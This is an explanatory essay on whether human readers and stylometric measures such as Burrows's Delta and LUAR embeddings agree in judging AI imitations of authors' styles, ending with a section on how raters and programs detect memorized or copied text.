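Two general readers who judged the same prompted pair agreed 55% of the time, slightly more than the 50% expected by chance. With 19 readers on each of 150 pairs, random answers would almost always give a kappa within about 0.01 of zero, but the readers' kappa was 0.10. If a panel's answers are evenly split across all pairs, that kappa means the readers divided roughly 66 to 34 on a typical pair, so the texts did influence their answers somewhat.

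Low agreement can come from noise, since a reader who skims or guesses may choose differently if she sees the same pair of passages again. It can also come from differences in taste. One reader may think Spanish slang makes a passage sound like Junot Díaz, while another cares more about the narrator's self-mockery, and each would give the same answer every time. Readers may also understand the question differently, with some comparing voice and others comparing story details.

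Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the low agreement to diverse tastes. That makes sense for quality, where general readers' kappa was 0.08 for prompted text and 0.12 after fine-tuning. It is less convincing for style, because readers were asked which passage matches the original, not which one they like. A reader who dislikes Díaz can still recognize writing that sounds like his. Showing the same readers the same pairs twice would distinguish differences in taste from noise, since only noise would make readers contradict their own earlier answers. Rewording the question would help only if readers had misunderstood it.

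General readers may also have disagreed because neither passage was clearly closer in the ways they notice. Their kappa on style rose from 0.10 to 0.26 when they judged fine-tuned text, although the question was the same. Even 0.26 understates their agreement. They chose the AI 80% of the time, so two of them would agree on 68% of pairs by chance, which leaves little room for agreement beyond chance. They actually agreed on about 77% of pairs, against 82% for the experts.

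General readers could also tell when a fine-tuned model had failed. Of the 30 models, only the one imitating Tony Tulathimutte, who writes transgressive comic fiction full of internet slang, lost on style. General readers made 63 of the 72 judgments for this model, and the two groups together chose the AI about 13 times. So even if all nine expert judgments went against the AI, at least about 50 of the general readers' judgments did too.

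In the University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026), Dhillon suggests two explanations for the Tulathimutte model's result, that it had too few books to learn from and that the voice itself is hard to imitate. The second seems more likely, because the study found no relationship between the amount of training text and readers' preference for the AI.

### What the experts agreed about

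The experts gave more specific reasons than the general readers. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) analysed the explanations readers had to write for each choice. General readers mostly mentioned flow, organisation and clarity, often saying that a passage was easier to follow. Experts wrote about narrative voice, syntax and imagery, and how these served the meaning.

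One pair consisted of a human imitation of Díaz and one by Gemini 1.5 Pro. The original is a fast, profane monologue by a man whose fiancée has caught him cheating with fifty women. In Gemini's version, he clings to shared memories "like a life raft in a sea of your own making". All three experts chose the human passage. They all objected to the AI's sentimentality or overwrought metaphors, and pointed to the punchy, conversational sentences that the human writer shared with Díaz. These are good reasons, and readers can check them against the passages.

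Three people who learned to read in the same way will tend to give the same answer whether or not it is correct. One expert explained that the original and the human imitation "show, whereas Excerpt 2 tells". "Show, don't tell" is a slogan of American creative-writing programs. It works for Díaz's paragraph, but a panel that applied it to every author would have a high kappa and would systematically underrate good imitations of novelists who explain a great deal.

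Experts may also have confused style with quality. For prompted text, the correlation between their style and quality judgments was 0.64, compared with 0.52 for general readers. After fine-tuning, it fell to 0.39 for experts and 0.45 for general readers. Some correlation is justified, since clumsy prose is a poor imitation of a good stylist. But an expert who finds a passage badly written may mark it as unlike the author without judging the resemblance separately.

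Their agreement can't be checked for accuracy because the question has no known answer. Readers compared two imitations, with the real author's passage serving only as a reference. Chakrabarty and Dhillon explain that they left the real passage out of the comparison because readers could have found it online, or might already have read the book and been biased towards it. That is a sensible reason, but without the real passage as an option, no independent fact establishes which imitation is closer.

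The experts' agreement is even harder to interpret because they both wrote and judged passages. They were judging people with the same training, who probably shared their idea of a good imitation, and some had spent hours imitating the same author for the study. Either fact could have favoured the human passages. But loyalty can't fully explain their choices, because the same experts chose the fine-tuned AI over their fellow writers 74% of the time.

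Experience in a trade doesn't guarantee agreement either. In *Skill Training with Corruption and Reconstruction Loop* (2026), five people compared 45 pairs of scripts for short online dramas and could pick either version or call a tie. Three were professionals (a screenwriter, a producer of AI dramas and a TikTok editor) and two were researchers on the project. Two raters gave the same answer only 52% of the time (kappa 0.197). The panel was tiny and judged preference, not style, but the low agreement fits the idea that Chakrabarty's experts agreed because they had similar training and not simply because they were professionals.

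### Which answer did Daniel Dennett write?

A test with a known answer can measure accuracy directly. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions, collected four answers to each from the model, and had people pick which of the five answers was Dennett's. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

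| Participants | Number | Correct | Share recognised, if the rest were guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on Dennett's work | 25 | 51% | 39% |
| Readers of Schwitzgebel's blog | 302 | 48% | 35% |
| Online research participants | 98 | 24% | 5% |

The last column assumes that people either recognised the right answer or picked one of the five at random. An expert who recognised 39% of the answers and guessed the rest would score $0.39 + 0.61 \times 0.2 = 0.51$.

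Experts were far more accurate than the general participants, but they were wrong about half the time. Schwitzgebel and colleagues had expected them to get 80% right. According to Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher*, nobody got all ten right and only one person got nine.

Blog readers scored only 0.3 of a question out of ten below people who knew Dennett's work professionally, a difference too small to mean much with 25 experts. General familiarity with philosophy seems to have provided most of the benefit, and specialist knowledge of Dennett little or none. The blog readers had chosen to click on a philosophy quiz, so they were not typical members of the public. The online participants answered five questions instead of ten and tried to identify the answer of "an actual human philosopher", with no mention of Dennett's style.

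On two of the ten questions, a single GPT-3 answer got more expert votes than Dennett's, even though wrong votes could be split among four GPT-3 answers. Without an answer key, a researcher would have recorded those two GPT-3 answers as the closest to Dennett, based on the judgment of people who had studied him for years.

However, Dennett's own answer may not have been the closest to his usual style, since he may have written an unusual answer and the model a more typical one. In that case, experts who chose the model's answer were wrong about authorship but could have been right about stylistic closeness. Experts could also use what they knew of his opinions, so the test doesn't isolate the ability to judge prose.

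General readers can do worse than chance at telling AI poems from human ones. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) describes an experiment by Porter and Machery in which non-expert readers were more likely to call GPT-3.5's poems human than poems by canonical poets. They also rated the AI poems higher on several qualities. Random guessing wouldn't lean consistently towards the wrong answer, so these readers must have shared a mistaken idea of what human poetry is like.

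### Were the experts judging style or spotting the AI?

An expert could prefer a human imitation of Díaz without knowing much about Díaz, because the other passage reads like a chatbot wrote it. Chakrabarty and colleagues tested this idea with Pangram, a commercial program that estimates how likely it is that an AI wrote a text. Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted AI passages and 3% of the fine-tuned ones (one of 30). Another detector, GPTZero, flagged 91% of the prompted passages and none of the fine-tuned ones. Neither program flagged a human passage at the cut-off the researchers chose.

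When experts compared prompted AI passages with human ones, a rise in Pangram's score from 0 to 1 cut the odds that they would choose a passage on style by a factor of 6.3. General readers' choices hardly depended on the score. But this adds little to the main result. Pangram scored nearly every human passage close to 0 and nearly every prompted AI passage close to 1, so its score mostly reflects whether a human or an AI wrote the text. The 6.3 is just the inverse of the odds ratio of 0.16, and it doesn't show whether the experts rejected the AI passages for sounding like AI or for not sounding like Díaz.

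The researchers also looked for the features behind the experts' preference, mainly clichés. They had a Claude model list the clichés in each passage, and two of the researchers independently checked the list, keeping only those both accepted. Cliché density, the percentage of a passage's words that belong to clichés, accounted for 16.4% of the link between Pangram's score and the experts' choices with prompted text. After fine-tuning, it accounted for 1.3%, which is indistinguishable from zero. Cliché density and two other features of the text together accounted for about a quarter of the link with prompted text.

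Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reversed the preference by removing AI quirks such as clichés. Their analysis supports the weaker claim that clichés were one visible part of what experts disliked. Most of the effect came from factors they didn't measure, possibly including a better likeness to the author.

The idea that experts were partly spotting AI is plausible, because some people are extremely good at it. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine freelancers to decide whether a person or a model had written each of a set of non-fiction articles. All nine judged the first 60, half of them by GPT-4o:

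| Annotators | AI articles they caught | Human articles they wrongly called AI | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four who rarely or never used language models for writing | 57% | 52% | 4.0 |
| Five who often did | 93% | 4% | 4.4 |

The five frequent users judged 300 articles, including some that a model had paraphrased or "humanized" to avoid detection, and their majority vote was wrong about one. They had no training and received no feedback on their answers. The group is very small, but the selection was reasonable. One of the first five recruits, who edited AI text daily, did almost perfectly, so the researchers recruited four more people with a similar background, who also did well.

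The other annotators were native English speakers with normal reading skills who relied on the wrong clues. They took any fancy word as a sign of AI and a neutral tone as proof of it. Frequent users knew which words the models overuse and noticed formulaic structure and vague, optimistic endings. Non-users were also confident in their mistakes, so asking raters how sure they were would not have identified the inaccurate ones.

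These annotators were familiar with AI text, which is a different expertise from a writer's training or a scholar's knowledge of one author. It overlaps with what Chakrabarty's experts complained about. In the University of Michigan interview, Dhillon says that they were especially sensitive to over-explained emotions, stock metaphors and unearned smoothness. These faults are common in chatbot prose, whichever author the chatbot is imitating. An expert who has learned to dislike them will pick the human passage nearly every time, and will agree with other experts, without judging how much the passage resembles the author's work.

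I don't think spotting AI explains all of the experts' agreement, though.

Expert readers still had a kappa of 0.54 on style for fine-tuned passages, which had lost most of the usual signs of AI writing and which Pangram rarely flagged. Their agreement must have come from something else, most likely how closely the passages resembled the author's writing.

Familiarity with AI text can also go out of date. One of Russell's five frequent users caught 87–100% of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 17% of those by o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model, and none of the humanized ones. This annotator relied too much on informality as a sign of a human writer. The other four kept the majority vote accurate.

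Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of their 28 experts after telling them that they had preferred AI passages. Many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing, and some questioned their own expertise. Preferring those passages wasn't a mistake, since nobody had asked the experts to identify AI writing. The interviews suggest that they had expected good style to be a sign of a human author, which it wasn't in text from fine-tuned models.

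### Newer models

The study tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024, and nobody seems to have directly repeated it with 2026 models. The experts' preference for human imitations over prompted ones is the result most likely to have changed. This preference varied even among the 2024 models, since experts chose Claude's style 38% of the time and Gemini's only 17%. If a newer model avoids stock metaphors, experts might choose its imitations as often as human ones, even without fine-tuning.

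The 3% figure for fine-tuned passages may not hold for current detectors. Pangram has released newer versions, and in *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts in a collection of 36,000 documents with only a simple prompt.

Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a *New York Times* quiz from March 2026 in which more than 86,000 readers compared AI and human passages, and 54% preferred the AI's. The readers chose to take the quiz, and it measured their preferences rather than how close the passages were to any author's style.

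*AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) gave avid readers of fiction two English translations of the same 8,000-word book excerpt, one by a professional translator and one by an AI system. The readers preferred the human translation but struggled to tell which one was the AI's. The quality of the AI translation also varied more within a book than that of the human translation.

A 450-word passage is too short to reveal that kind of unevenness. Dhillon is fairly confident that the imitation of style would carry over to longer work, because a voice shows up quickly, but he expects plot and consistency to be harder. Neither the experts nor the general readers in his study read passages long enough to test this.

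## Where do stylometry and human readers disagree about style?

Chakrabarty's readers compared imitations without an answer key, so nobody could check which readers were right. Stylometry is perfectly reliable, because a program gives the same score to the same pair of texts every time, however they are labeled. Its validity is less certain, because a count of common words may not measure what readers mean by an author's style.

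### Counting the small words

The best-known stylometric measure is Delta, which the literary scholar John Burrows published in 2002. It compares how often two texts use very common words such as "the", "and" and "but". *Is Luke the Author of a Gospel and the Acts* (2026) explains that authors use these words unconsciously and that they carry little meaning. Their rates should therefore depend more on habit than on subject matter. Burrows started with the 150 most frequent words, according to *More than Word Frequencies* (2012), and later researchers have mostly used 50 to 500.

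Pronin and Kazartsev (2026), in *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics*, set out the calculation, which has three steps:

1. Find the most frequent words in a collection of texts, and work out how often each text uses each of them.
2. Standardize the rates. For each word, subtract the collection's average rate and divide by the standard deviation. The result is a z-score, which shows how far a text is above or below average for that word, relative to how much texts usually differ.
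3. For each word, take the difference between the two texts' z-scores, ignoring the sign. Then average the differences.

If texts $A$ and $B$ have z-scores $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and $b_1, \dots, b_n$ for the $n$ words, this is

$$\Delta(A, B) = \frac{|a_1 - b_1| + |a_2 - b_2| + \dots + |a_n - b_n|}{n}$$

A lower Delta means a closer style. The table gives invented rates per 100 words for an author, an imitation of that author, and a text by someone else, with z-scores in brackets.

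| Word | Average rate | Standard deviation | Author | Imitation | Third text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 5.5 | 1.0 | 6.5 (1.0) | 6.0 (0.5) | 5.0 (−0.5) |
| and | 3.3 | 0.6 | 4.5 (2.0) | 3.0 (−0.5) | 3.9 (1.0) |
| but | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 (1.0) | 0.5 (0.0) | 0.7 (2.0) |

The imitation's z-scores differ from the author's by 0.5, 2.5 and 1.0, so its Delta is $4.0/3 = 1.33$. The third text's z-scores differ by 1.5, 1.0 and 1.0, so its Delta is $3.5/3 = 1.17$. By this measure, the third text is closer to the author than the imitation is, even though its writer wasn't imitating anyone.

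Most of the stylometric distance between the imitation and the author's writing comes from the word "and". In a 300-word passage, the author would use it 13 or 14 times and the imitator 9 times. Few readers would notice the difference, and a reader who had just enjoyed the imitation's dry dialogue would probably not change her opinion of the imitation if told.

Delta also depends on the other texts in the collection. Suppose the researcher adds writers who vary a lot in their use of "and", which raises its standard deviation from 0.6 to 1.5 and leaves the other two words' standard deviations unchanged. The differences on "and" shrink to 1.0 for the imitation and 0.4 for the third text. The Deltas become 0.83 and 0.97, so the imitation is now closer. People's similarity ratings likewise shift with the other items in a batch.

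Delta is less reliable on short passages. The author in the example would use "but" about twice in 300 words. One more or one fewer use changes the rate by 0.33 per 100 words, which is 3.3 standard deviations and can move this three-word Delta by 1.1. With a list of 150 words, a chance difference in one word has less effect, but 300 words is still a small sample of an author's habits, and many rating studies use passages of about that length.

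Researchers have proposed many variants of Delta. Cosine Delta, for example, compares the overall pattern of two texts' z-scores instead of adding up the differences. Pronin and Kazartsev note that no variant is best for every language and collection, so a researcher who dislikes the result from one could easily find another that disagrees.

### Letting a model learn what style is

A style embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, without needing a list of words. Developers train the model on many texts by known authors so that texts by the same person get similar numbers and texts by different people get dissimilar ones. The distance between two new texts is usually the cosine distance, which is 0 when their lists of numbers point in the same direction and grows as the directions diverge.

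Stylometry can tell authors apart very well. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) tested six embeddings on Amazon reviews by 2,144 people. The best was a version of LUAR, a widely used embedding trained on Reddit texts. On average, two reviews by the same person were 0.20 apart and two by different people were 0.37 apart. LUAR placed a same-author pair closer together than a different-author pair about 96% of the time (AUC 0.96). Each person's reviews covered different product categories, so LUAR couldn't have matched them by product type.

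However, LUAR is trained to tell Reddit authors apart, so it learns any feature that helps, including what they write about. If one user posts mostly about fishing, the model can recognise that user by topic. *StyleDistance* (2024) criticises LUAR for mixing style with content, and offers an embedding trained on artificial examples that keep the content the same while the style changes.

A benchmark called *STEB* (2026) suggests that the criticism is fair. Some of its tests come from PAN, a series of authorship competitions. In recent competitions, the easy documents covered several topics, while the hard ones stayed on one, so topic no longer revealed the author. CISR, another embedding, was designed to ignore content.

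| Embedding | Easy tests | Hard tests | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUAR | 86.8 | 61.1 | 25.7 |
| CISR | 79.4 | 65.6 | 13.8 |
| StyleDistance | 75.5 | 62.2 | 13.3 |

LUAR clearly leads on the easy tests but loses that lead on the hard ones. The performance of the two embeddings built to ignore content drops about half as much. None of the three does well on the hard tests, which are the closest to how a rating study would use them, since an imitation and the author's own passage often share a subject.

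The same training works for images grouped by artist, but subject matter is an even bigger problem there. A network that seems to have learned Monet's brushwork may only have learned to recognize water lilies. A fair test against human viewers would show both the same target picture and several candidates, only one of them by the same artist, and count how often each chose correctly. The matching picture would have a different subject from the target.

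### Eighty-one people edit an AI's draft

*Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao et al., 2026) compared an embedding with the writers themselves, who ought to know their own style best. Each of 81 participants picked six kinds of personal writing from a list of eight, which included wedding vows and an apology letter. They wrote two of the texts alone. For the other four, they listed some details, OpenAI's o4-mini turned the list into a draft of about 150 words, and they spent at least two minutes editing it to sound like themselves. They rated how well each text captured their style on a scale from 1 to 5.

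The researchers used LUAR to measure how close the texts were because it was the best embedding at identifying who had written the unassisted texts. They report differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

| Comparison | Size of the gap (g) |
|---|---|
| LUAR: editing moved the draft towards the participant's own writing | 0.55 |
| LUAR: editing moved the draft away from AI text | 0.41 |
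| LUAR: the edited text was closer to AI text than to the participant's own writing | 1.43 |
| Participants: the edited text captured their style better than the draft | 0.56 |
| Participants: the edited text captured their style better than their own writing | 0.01 |

Editing AI text brought it closer to the participants' own style by about half a standard deviation, both in their ratings and as measured by the LUAR embedding. The two measures differed on how close the edited text ended up. Participants rated it as true to their style as text they had written alone, and the 95% interval for the difference (−0.17 to 0.19) rules out a large one. As measured by LUAR, most of the AI's style remained, and the edited texts were closer to other participants' edited texts than to their own authors' unassisted writing (g = 1.14).

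Individual participants' ratings correlated only weakly (0.24) with scores from the LUAR embedding. If both follow a bell curve, the ratings and scores would agree on which of two texts was more like the writer's about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some of that weakness may come from noise, since a 5-point rating and a 150-word text are both crude, and noise lowers a correlation even when two measures capture the same thing.

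Bias might explain part of the 1.43 gap, though noise can't. Participants did different tasks alone and with AI, so the researchers might have compared someone's edited apology with a eulogy she wrote alone. An embedding that responds to content would score those two texts as less similar in style than they are. Baumler and colleagues had only two unassisted texts per person as a reference, and they accept that they may have underestimated how well the edited texts matched each person's style.

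The participants weren't neutral judges either, because they had just spent several minutes trying to make the text sound like them and had supplied some of its details. A friend who knew their letters might have noticed AI phrasing that they missed, but the study included no other readers.

The edits show how differently people and embeddings treat style. Some changes were matters of taste, such as "help" for "assistance". Others were nonstandard, including apparent typos, and brought the text closer to the participant's own writing as measured by LUAR. A writer's typos are a habit, but few people would mention them when describing their voice. Some participants cut flowery phrases, while others added clichés like "She will forever be a part of our lives". Chakrabarty's experts disliked clichés in AI prose, but for these writers they were part of sounding like themselves.

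### Measuring imitations against their authors

The participants in that study were ordinary people whose styles the model had not encountered in training. Famous authors should be easier to imitate, because training data includes a great deal of writing by and about them.

In *Beyond the surface*, Mikros (2025) had GPT-4o write 45 short stories on nine themes that Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea* and Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* share. Nine stories were in the model's own style, and 18 imitated each author. For half of the imitations, the model first received a 15,000-word excerpt from the novel. Mikros then compared the stories and the novels by Cosine Delta, using the 1,000 most frequent words.

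The analysis grouped the two novels together, apart from all the imitations. An ordinary reader would surely put the terse fishing stories with Hemingway and the Gothic ones with Shelley instead. The novels' much greater length may have contributed to the grouping, but Mikros also found specific differences between the novels and the imitations.

Hemingway's novel averages 14.2 words per sentence, and GPT-4o's imitations came close, at 13.0 with the excerpt and 13.5 without. But Hemingway repeats words much more than GPT-4o does. His novel has about 346 different words in every 1,000, while the imitations had 427 with the excerpt and 478 without. Readers associate short sentences with Hemingway, but most have probably never noticed how often he repeats words.

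In *Stylometric comparisons of human versus AI-generated creative writing*, O'Sullivan (2025) applied Burrows's Delta, with the 100 most frequent words, to short stories about people who fall in love with artificial humans. Crowdworkers had written 250 of the stories, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written 80, and Llama 3 had written 50. Each model's stories formed a tight cluster, GPT-4's tighter than GPT-3.5's, while the human stories spread out widely. This is partly expected, since the human stories came from 250 people with different styles, while a model asked the same thing repeatedly has roughly one style. The models weren't imitating anyone, so the study doesn't test imitation, though it is sometimes taken as evidence about it. It does show that a model has a recognisable style of its own, which it has to overcome to imitate another writer.

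In *Decoding AI Authorship*, Alsadhan (2026) had three models from 2024 imitate poems by Walt Whitman and William Wordsworth and tweets by Donald Trump and Barack Obama, then tested how well classifiers could tell the imitations from the originals. A classifier using only eight features of the text did so about as accurately as a large neural network. The most useful feature was perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict.

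A classifier can reach high accuracy on this task even when the imitations are close to their authors, because it needs only one consistent difference. Gupta and Ishihara trained a classifier to tell six language models and human reviewers apart by their words, and it was right 87% of the time. The list of its most useful words has "I've", "it's" and "don't" twice each, probably because some of the writers used curly apostrophes and others straight ones. A classifier could use apostrophes to tell a text from an author's own work even if the text matched the author in every way a reader cares about.

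The main part of Gupta and Ishihara's study tested more recent models, all available in January 2026. They picked the 100 Amazon reviewers with the most consistent styles and gave each model three of a reviewer's texts, about 2,100 words in total. The model then had to write a review of 600 to 900 words in the same style about another kind of product. If LUAR put the result within 0.265 of the originals, the distance that best separated same-author from different-author pairs, the imitation counted as a success. These are the results for the simpler of two prompts:

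| Model | Average distance from the reviewer | Successful imitations | Sentences copied exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.31 | 29% | 743 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.38 | 2% | 11 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.45 | 3% | 38 |
| GPT 5.2 | 0.45 | 0% | 2 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.49 | 0% | 34 |

Two reviews by different people were 0.37 apart on average, so most of the models' reviews were less like the target reviewer's than a random stranger's would be. Gemini seemed to be the exception, but the researchers found that it had copied sentences from the texts it was given, on a scale that no reviewer matched. The reviewers had only 58 identical sentences between the two halves of their own texts. The second prompt told the models not to copy, but Gemini still reused 690 sentences, and its success rate rose to 36%.

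An embedding can therefore give text a high score for stylistic closeness when the text is really derivative. A human panel could make the same mistake, but a reader who saw the original reviews next to Gemini's would have a good chance of spotting a whole repeated sentence, which LUAR cannot flag. Nearly all the other models had the opposite fault and reused fewer of the reviewers' phrases than the reviewers did themselves. Pet phrases are part of a person's style, and a model that never copies will lose them.

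### People and programs on the same texts

None of those studies asked readers about the imitations, so they can't show how often readers and programs disagree. Researchers have rarely given both the same texts and the same question. A Romanian literary hoax comes closer to that comparison than most of the experiments do.

Mateiu Caragiale left a novel unfinished when he died in 1936. In the 1970s, a continuation circulated among Romanian writers and critics, some of whom briefly thought it might be genuine. Then Radu Albala, a writer and admirer of Caragiale, revealed that he had written it and had meant it to pass as Caragiale's. In *Analyzing Large Language Models' pastiche ability*, Dinu, Florescu and Dinu (2025) trained a classifier on five other texts by each man, using features such as function words and punctuation. The classifier attributed the continuation to Albala with a probability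 of 72%.

The classifier was right where some well-read people had been wrong, but the comparison favours the classifier because it had to choose between two named candidates and had samples from both, while the readers in the 1970s had no reason to think of Albala. An earlier classifier by members of the same group attributed the continuation to him with a probability of only 50.6%. The whole collection had 18 texts. Still, Albala's continuation was closer to Caragiale's style than any of Albala's other works were, though the later classifier could still identify him as the author.

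The same researchers asked six language models to continue the novel. They scored how closely each text's function words matched Caragiale's, with higher scores meaning a closer match. Albala scored 0.66, and the models scored between 0.47 and 0.63. The researchers' own reading also put Albala ahead.

The largest direct comparison tested whether a text was written by an AI, not whose style it resembled. For *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle*, Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues (2025) collected 100 comments that Japanese citizens had sent to the government and had seven AI systems write 350 more. A classifier that used function words, parts of speech and phrase patterns was right 99.8% of the time. The 403 people who judged a sample of the texts did poorly. They were more likely to think a text was written by a human, and more confident in their answers,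 when it came from OpenAI's o1 than when it came from the older GPT-4o.

That gap is partly due to practice, since the classifier was trained on hundreds of labelled comments and the people had seen no examples. Russell's frequent ChatGPT users did almost as well as the program on English articles without any training in the experiment, so people can learn to notice these patterns. When asked how they had decided, the Japanese participants mostly mentioned phrasing, conjunctions, word endings and punctuation. The classifier measured some of the same features, but the participants apparently couldn't judge their rates by eye.

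*Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (2026) has the human task that most closely matches what the embedding measures. Twenty-four students read an original post and two AI rewrites of it, and chose the rewrite that sounded more like the same writer. All three texts had the same content, so subject couldn't sway the choice. The students agreed slightly more often when the two rewrites were further apart in style according to an embedding, with a rank correlation of 0.17. One would expect this direction if people and the embedding respond to some of the same things, but the relationship is very weak, and agreement among three to five raters per item is a noisy measure. The result also doesn't show whether raters chose the rewrite that the embedding placed closer to the original.

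*StyleDistance* reports that every embedding it tested beat people at judging the results of style transfer, the task of rewriting a text in another style. How well people do in such a comparison depends on who they are. *HyperStyler* (2026) screened its raters first. Each applicant saw five texts by each of two authors and had to say which author had written another text, and only those who got three such items right could take part. Someone who guesses has a one in eight chance of passing, so the screen removes most guessers but not all.

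### Which answer to use

When a program and a panel disagree, the readers may have missed real features of the texts, such as the rate of "and", the repeated vocabulary in Hemingway or the function words in Albala's continuation. These features come from habits that authors rarely notice, and an imitator who copies only what readers notice will get them wrong.

Another possible explanation is that the readers responded to something the program can't count. Chakrabarty's experts explained their choices by narrative voice, imagery and how a passage served its meaning. A narrator who mocks himself and one who pities himself could use "the" and "and" at the same rates. An embedding might register some of that difference, but it learned from Reddit posts whose authors were mostly not trying to sustain a narrator. Baumler and colleagues consider both explanations for their own result and don't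 choose between them. Their data can't settle the question because the study didn't measure which features the participants noticed.

Stylometry and a human reader can disagree about the same pair of texts and both be right, so the choice between them depends on what the researcher wants to know. Authorship is a matter of fact, and unnoticed habits are the better evidence for it because an imitator won't think to fake them. Gupta and Ishihara cite two British criminal cases, those of Danielle Jones and Jenny Nicholl, in which the perpetrators sent text messages in the victims' style. The investigators needed to know who had typed the messages, regardless of how convincing they seemed.

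For the family who received those messages, the opposite was true, because a fraud succeeds if its reader believes it, however badly it would score on Delta. Similarly, if a novelist fears that AI imitations will take her readers, what matters is how the imitations read to those readers, since that will decide whether they buy them. Judge Frank asked lay listeners about songs for the same reason. An imitation that her readers couldn't tell from her own work could hurt her even if its Delta were high, while one they found lifeless would do her little harm even if its Delta were low.

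The weak correlations of 0.24 and 0.17 are a poor basis for using an embedding as a cheap substitute for human readers when developing a model to imitate authors, and Gemini's copied sentences show that a model can score well by copying. An embedding is safer for comparing two versions of the same system on the same topics, because its bias towards content affects both about equally. A separate count of copied text can then catch the most obvious way to inflate the score.

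## Can raters tell when an output was memorized?

Raters rarely have the source texts they would need to detect copying like Gemini's. They usually see only the output, perhaps with one sample of the author's work. To judge whether another text contains the same words, someone has to find the possible source and then compare the output with it, and finding the source is much harder for both people and programs.

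### Finding the source

Suppose a model's story includes a paragraph copied from a little-known novel that one reader in 50 would recognise. A panel of 20 people has only a 33% chance ($1 - 0.98^{20}$) of including anyone who would recognise it. Everyone else can only guess from how the paragraph sounds. If one rater recognises it and gives it a 7 out of 7 for copying, while the other 19 give it a 2, the average is 2.25. If the paragraph came from a novel that half of the panel knew well, the average would be 4.5, although the model copied just as much. When raters aren't shown the source, their average score mostly reflects how familiar the source is to them.

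Gupta and Pruthi measured the two steps separately, using programs in place of people. For Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, GPT-4o wrote 480 research proposals, each a disguised rewording of one published paper. Two language models then tried to detect the plagiarism under three conditions:

| What the model had | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal and its source paper | 88.8% | 89.0% |
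| The proposal and a search tool for academic papers | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| The proposal alone | 1.3% | 32.7% |

If the models compared texts equally well whenever their search succeeded, GPT-4o found the source about 77% of the time (68.5/89.0) and Claude about 58%. GPT-4o probably did better from memory because it had written the plagiarised proposals itself. The academic search system OpenScholar and the commercial plagiarism checker Turnitin caught none of the 36 proposals they received.

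Every proposal in this test was plagiarised, so a program that labelled everything "plagiarised" would have scored 100%. The figures measure how often each method detected copying, but not how often it would flag original work.

### How much overlap counts as copying?

Once someone has a candidate source, the simplest way for a program to compare the two texts is to find the longest run of consecutive words they share. Researchers who study memorization usually require a match of 50 tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model processes), or about 37 words, because a run that long is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Another method splits a text into n-grams, or runs of *n* words, and counts how many appear in the source or in a large collection of texts. Other measures allow small changes. Edit distance, for example, counts the words one would have to insert, delete or replace to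 turn one text into the other.

These measures can disagree about a single sentence. Here is an invented source and an invented model output:

- Source: "The ferry was late again, and Marta stood on the pier with her father's coat folded over one arm, counting the gulls because there was nothing else to count."
- Output: "The ferry was late once more, and Marta stood on the dock with her father's coat draped over one arm, counting the gulls since there was nothing else to count."

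Any reader who saw both would call the second a copy. But the two texts share at most six words in a row, so a rule that requires ten identical words in a row would not flag it.

BLEU, a score first used for machine translation, counts how many of the output's single words, pairs, triples and runs of four also appear in the source, and takes the geometric mean of the four shares:

$$\left(\frac{25}{30} \cdot \frac{20}{29} \cdot \frac{15}{28} \cdot \frac{10}{27}\right)^{1/4} = 0.58$$

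ROUGE-L counts the words that appear in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps. It finds 25, out of 29 in the source and 30 in the output, which gives a score of 0.85. The cut-offs below all come from studies of memorization or copying:

| Rule | Result for the ferry sentence | Copy? |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 consecutive words in common | 6 | No |
| BLEU above 0.75 | 0.58 | No |
| ROUGE-L above 0.8 | 0.85 | Yes |

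The ten-word rule can just as easily make the opposite error. Suppose a character in another story says, "At the end of the day, it is what it is." The rule flags the line because those eleven words almost certainly appear in any very large collection of text, but no reader would think the writer took them from a particular book. Raising the minimum to 37 words would clear the line, but a model could then copy a whole chapter, changing one word in every seven, without breaking the rule.

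In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) repeated a standard test in which a model continues a passage from its training data. They counted near-copies with a BLEU score above 0.75 as well as exact copies, and found up to twice as many memorized continuations as with exact matching alone. They chose the cut-off by looking at examples and warned that a human judge might not agree with every case, so this well-known rule only estimates what readers would consider a near-copy.

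A newer measure handles small edits by joining matches together. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, compare a model's output with a whole book in three steps:

1. Find all the runs of identical words that appear in the same order in both texts.
2. Join runs separated by no more than two words, and drop any resulting block with fewer than 20 matching words.
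3. Join the remaining blocks if they are separated by no more than ten words, and keep only those with at least 100 matching words.

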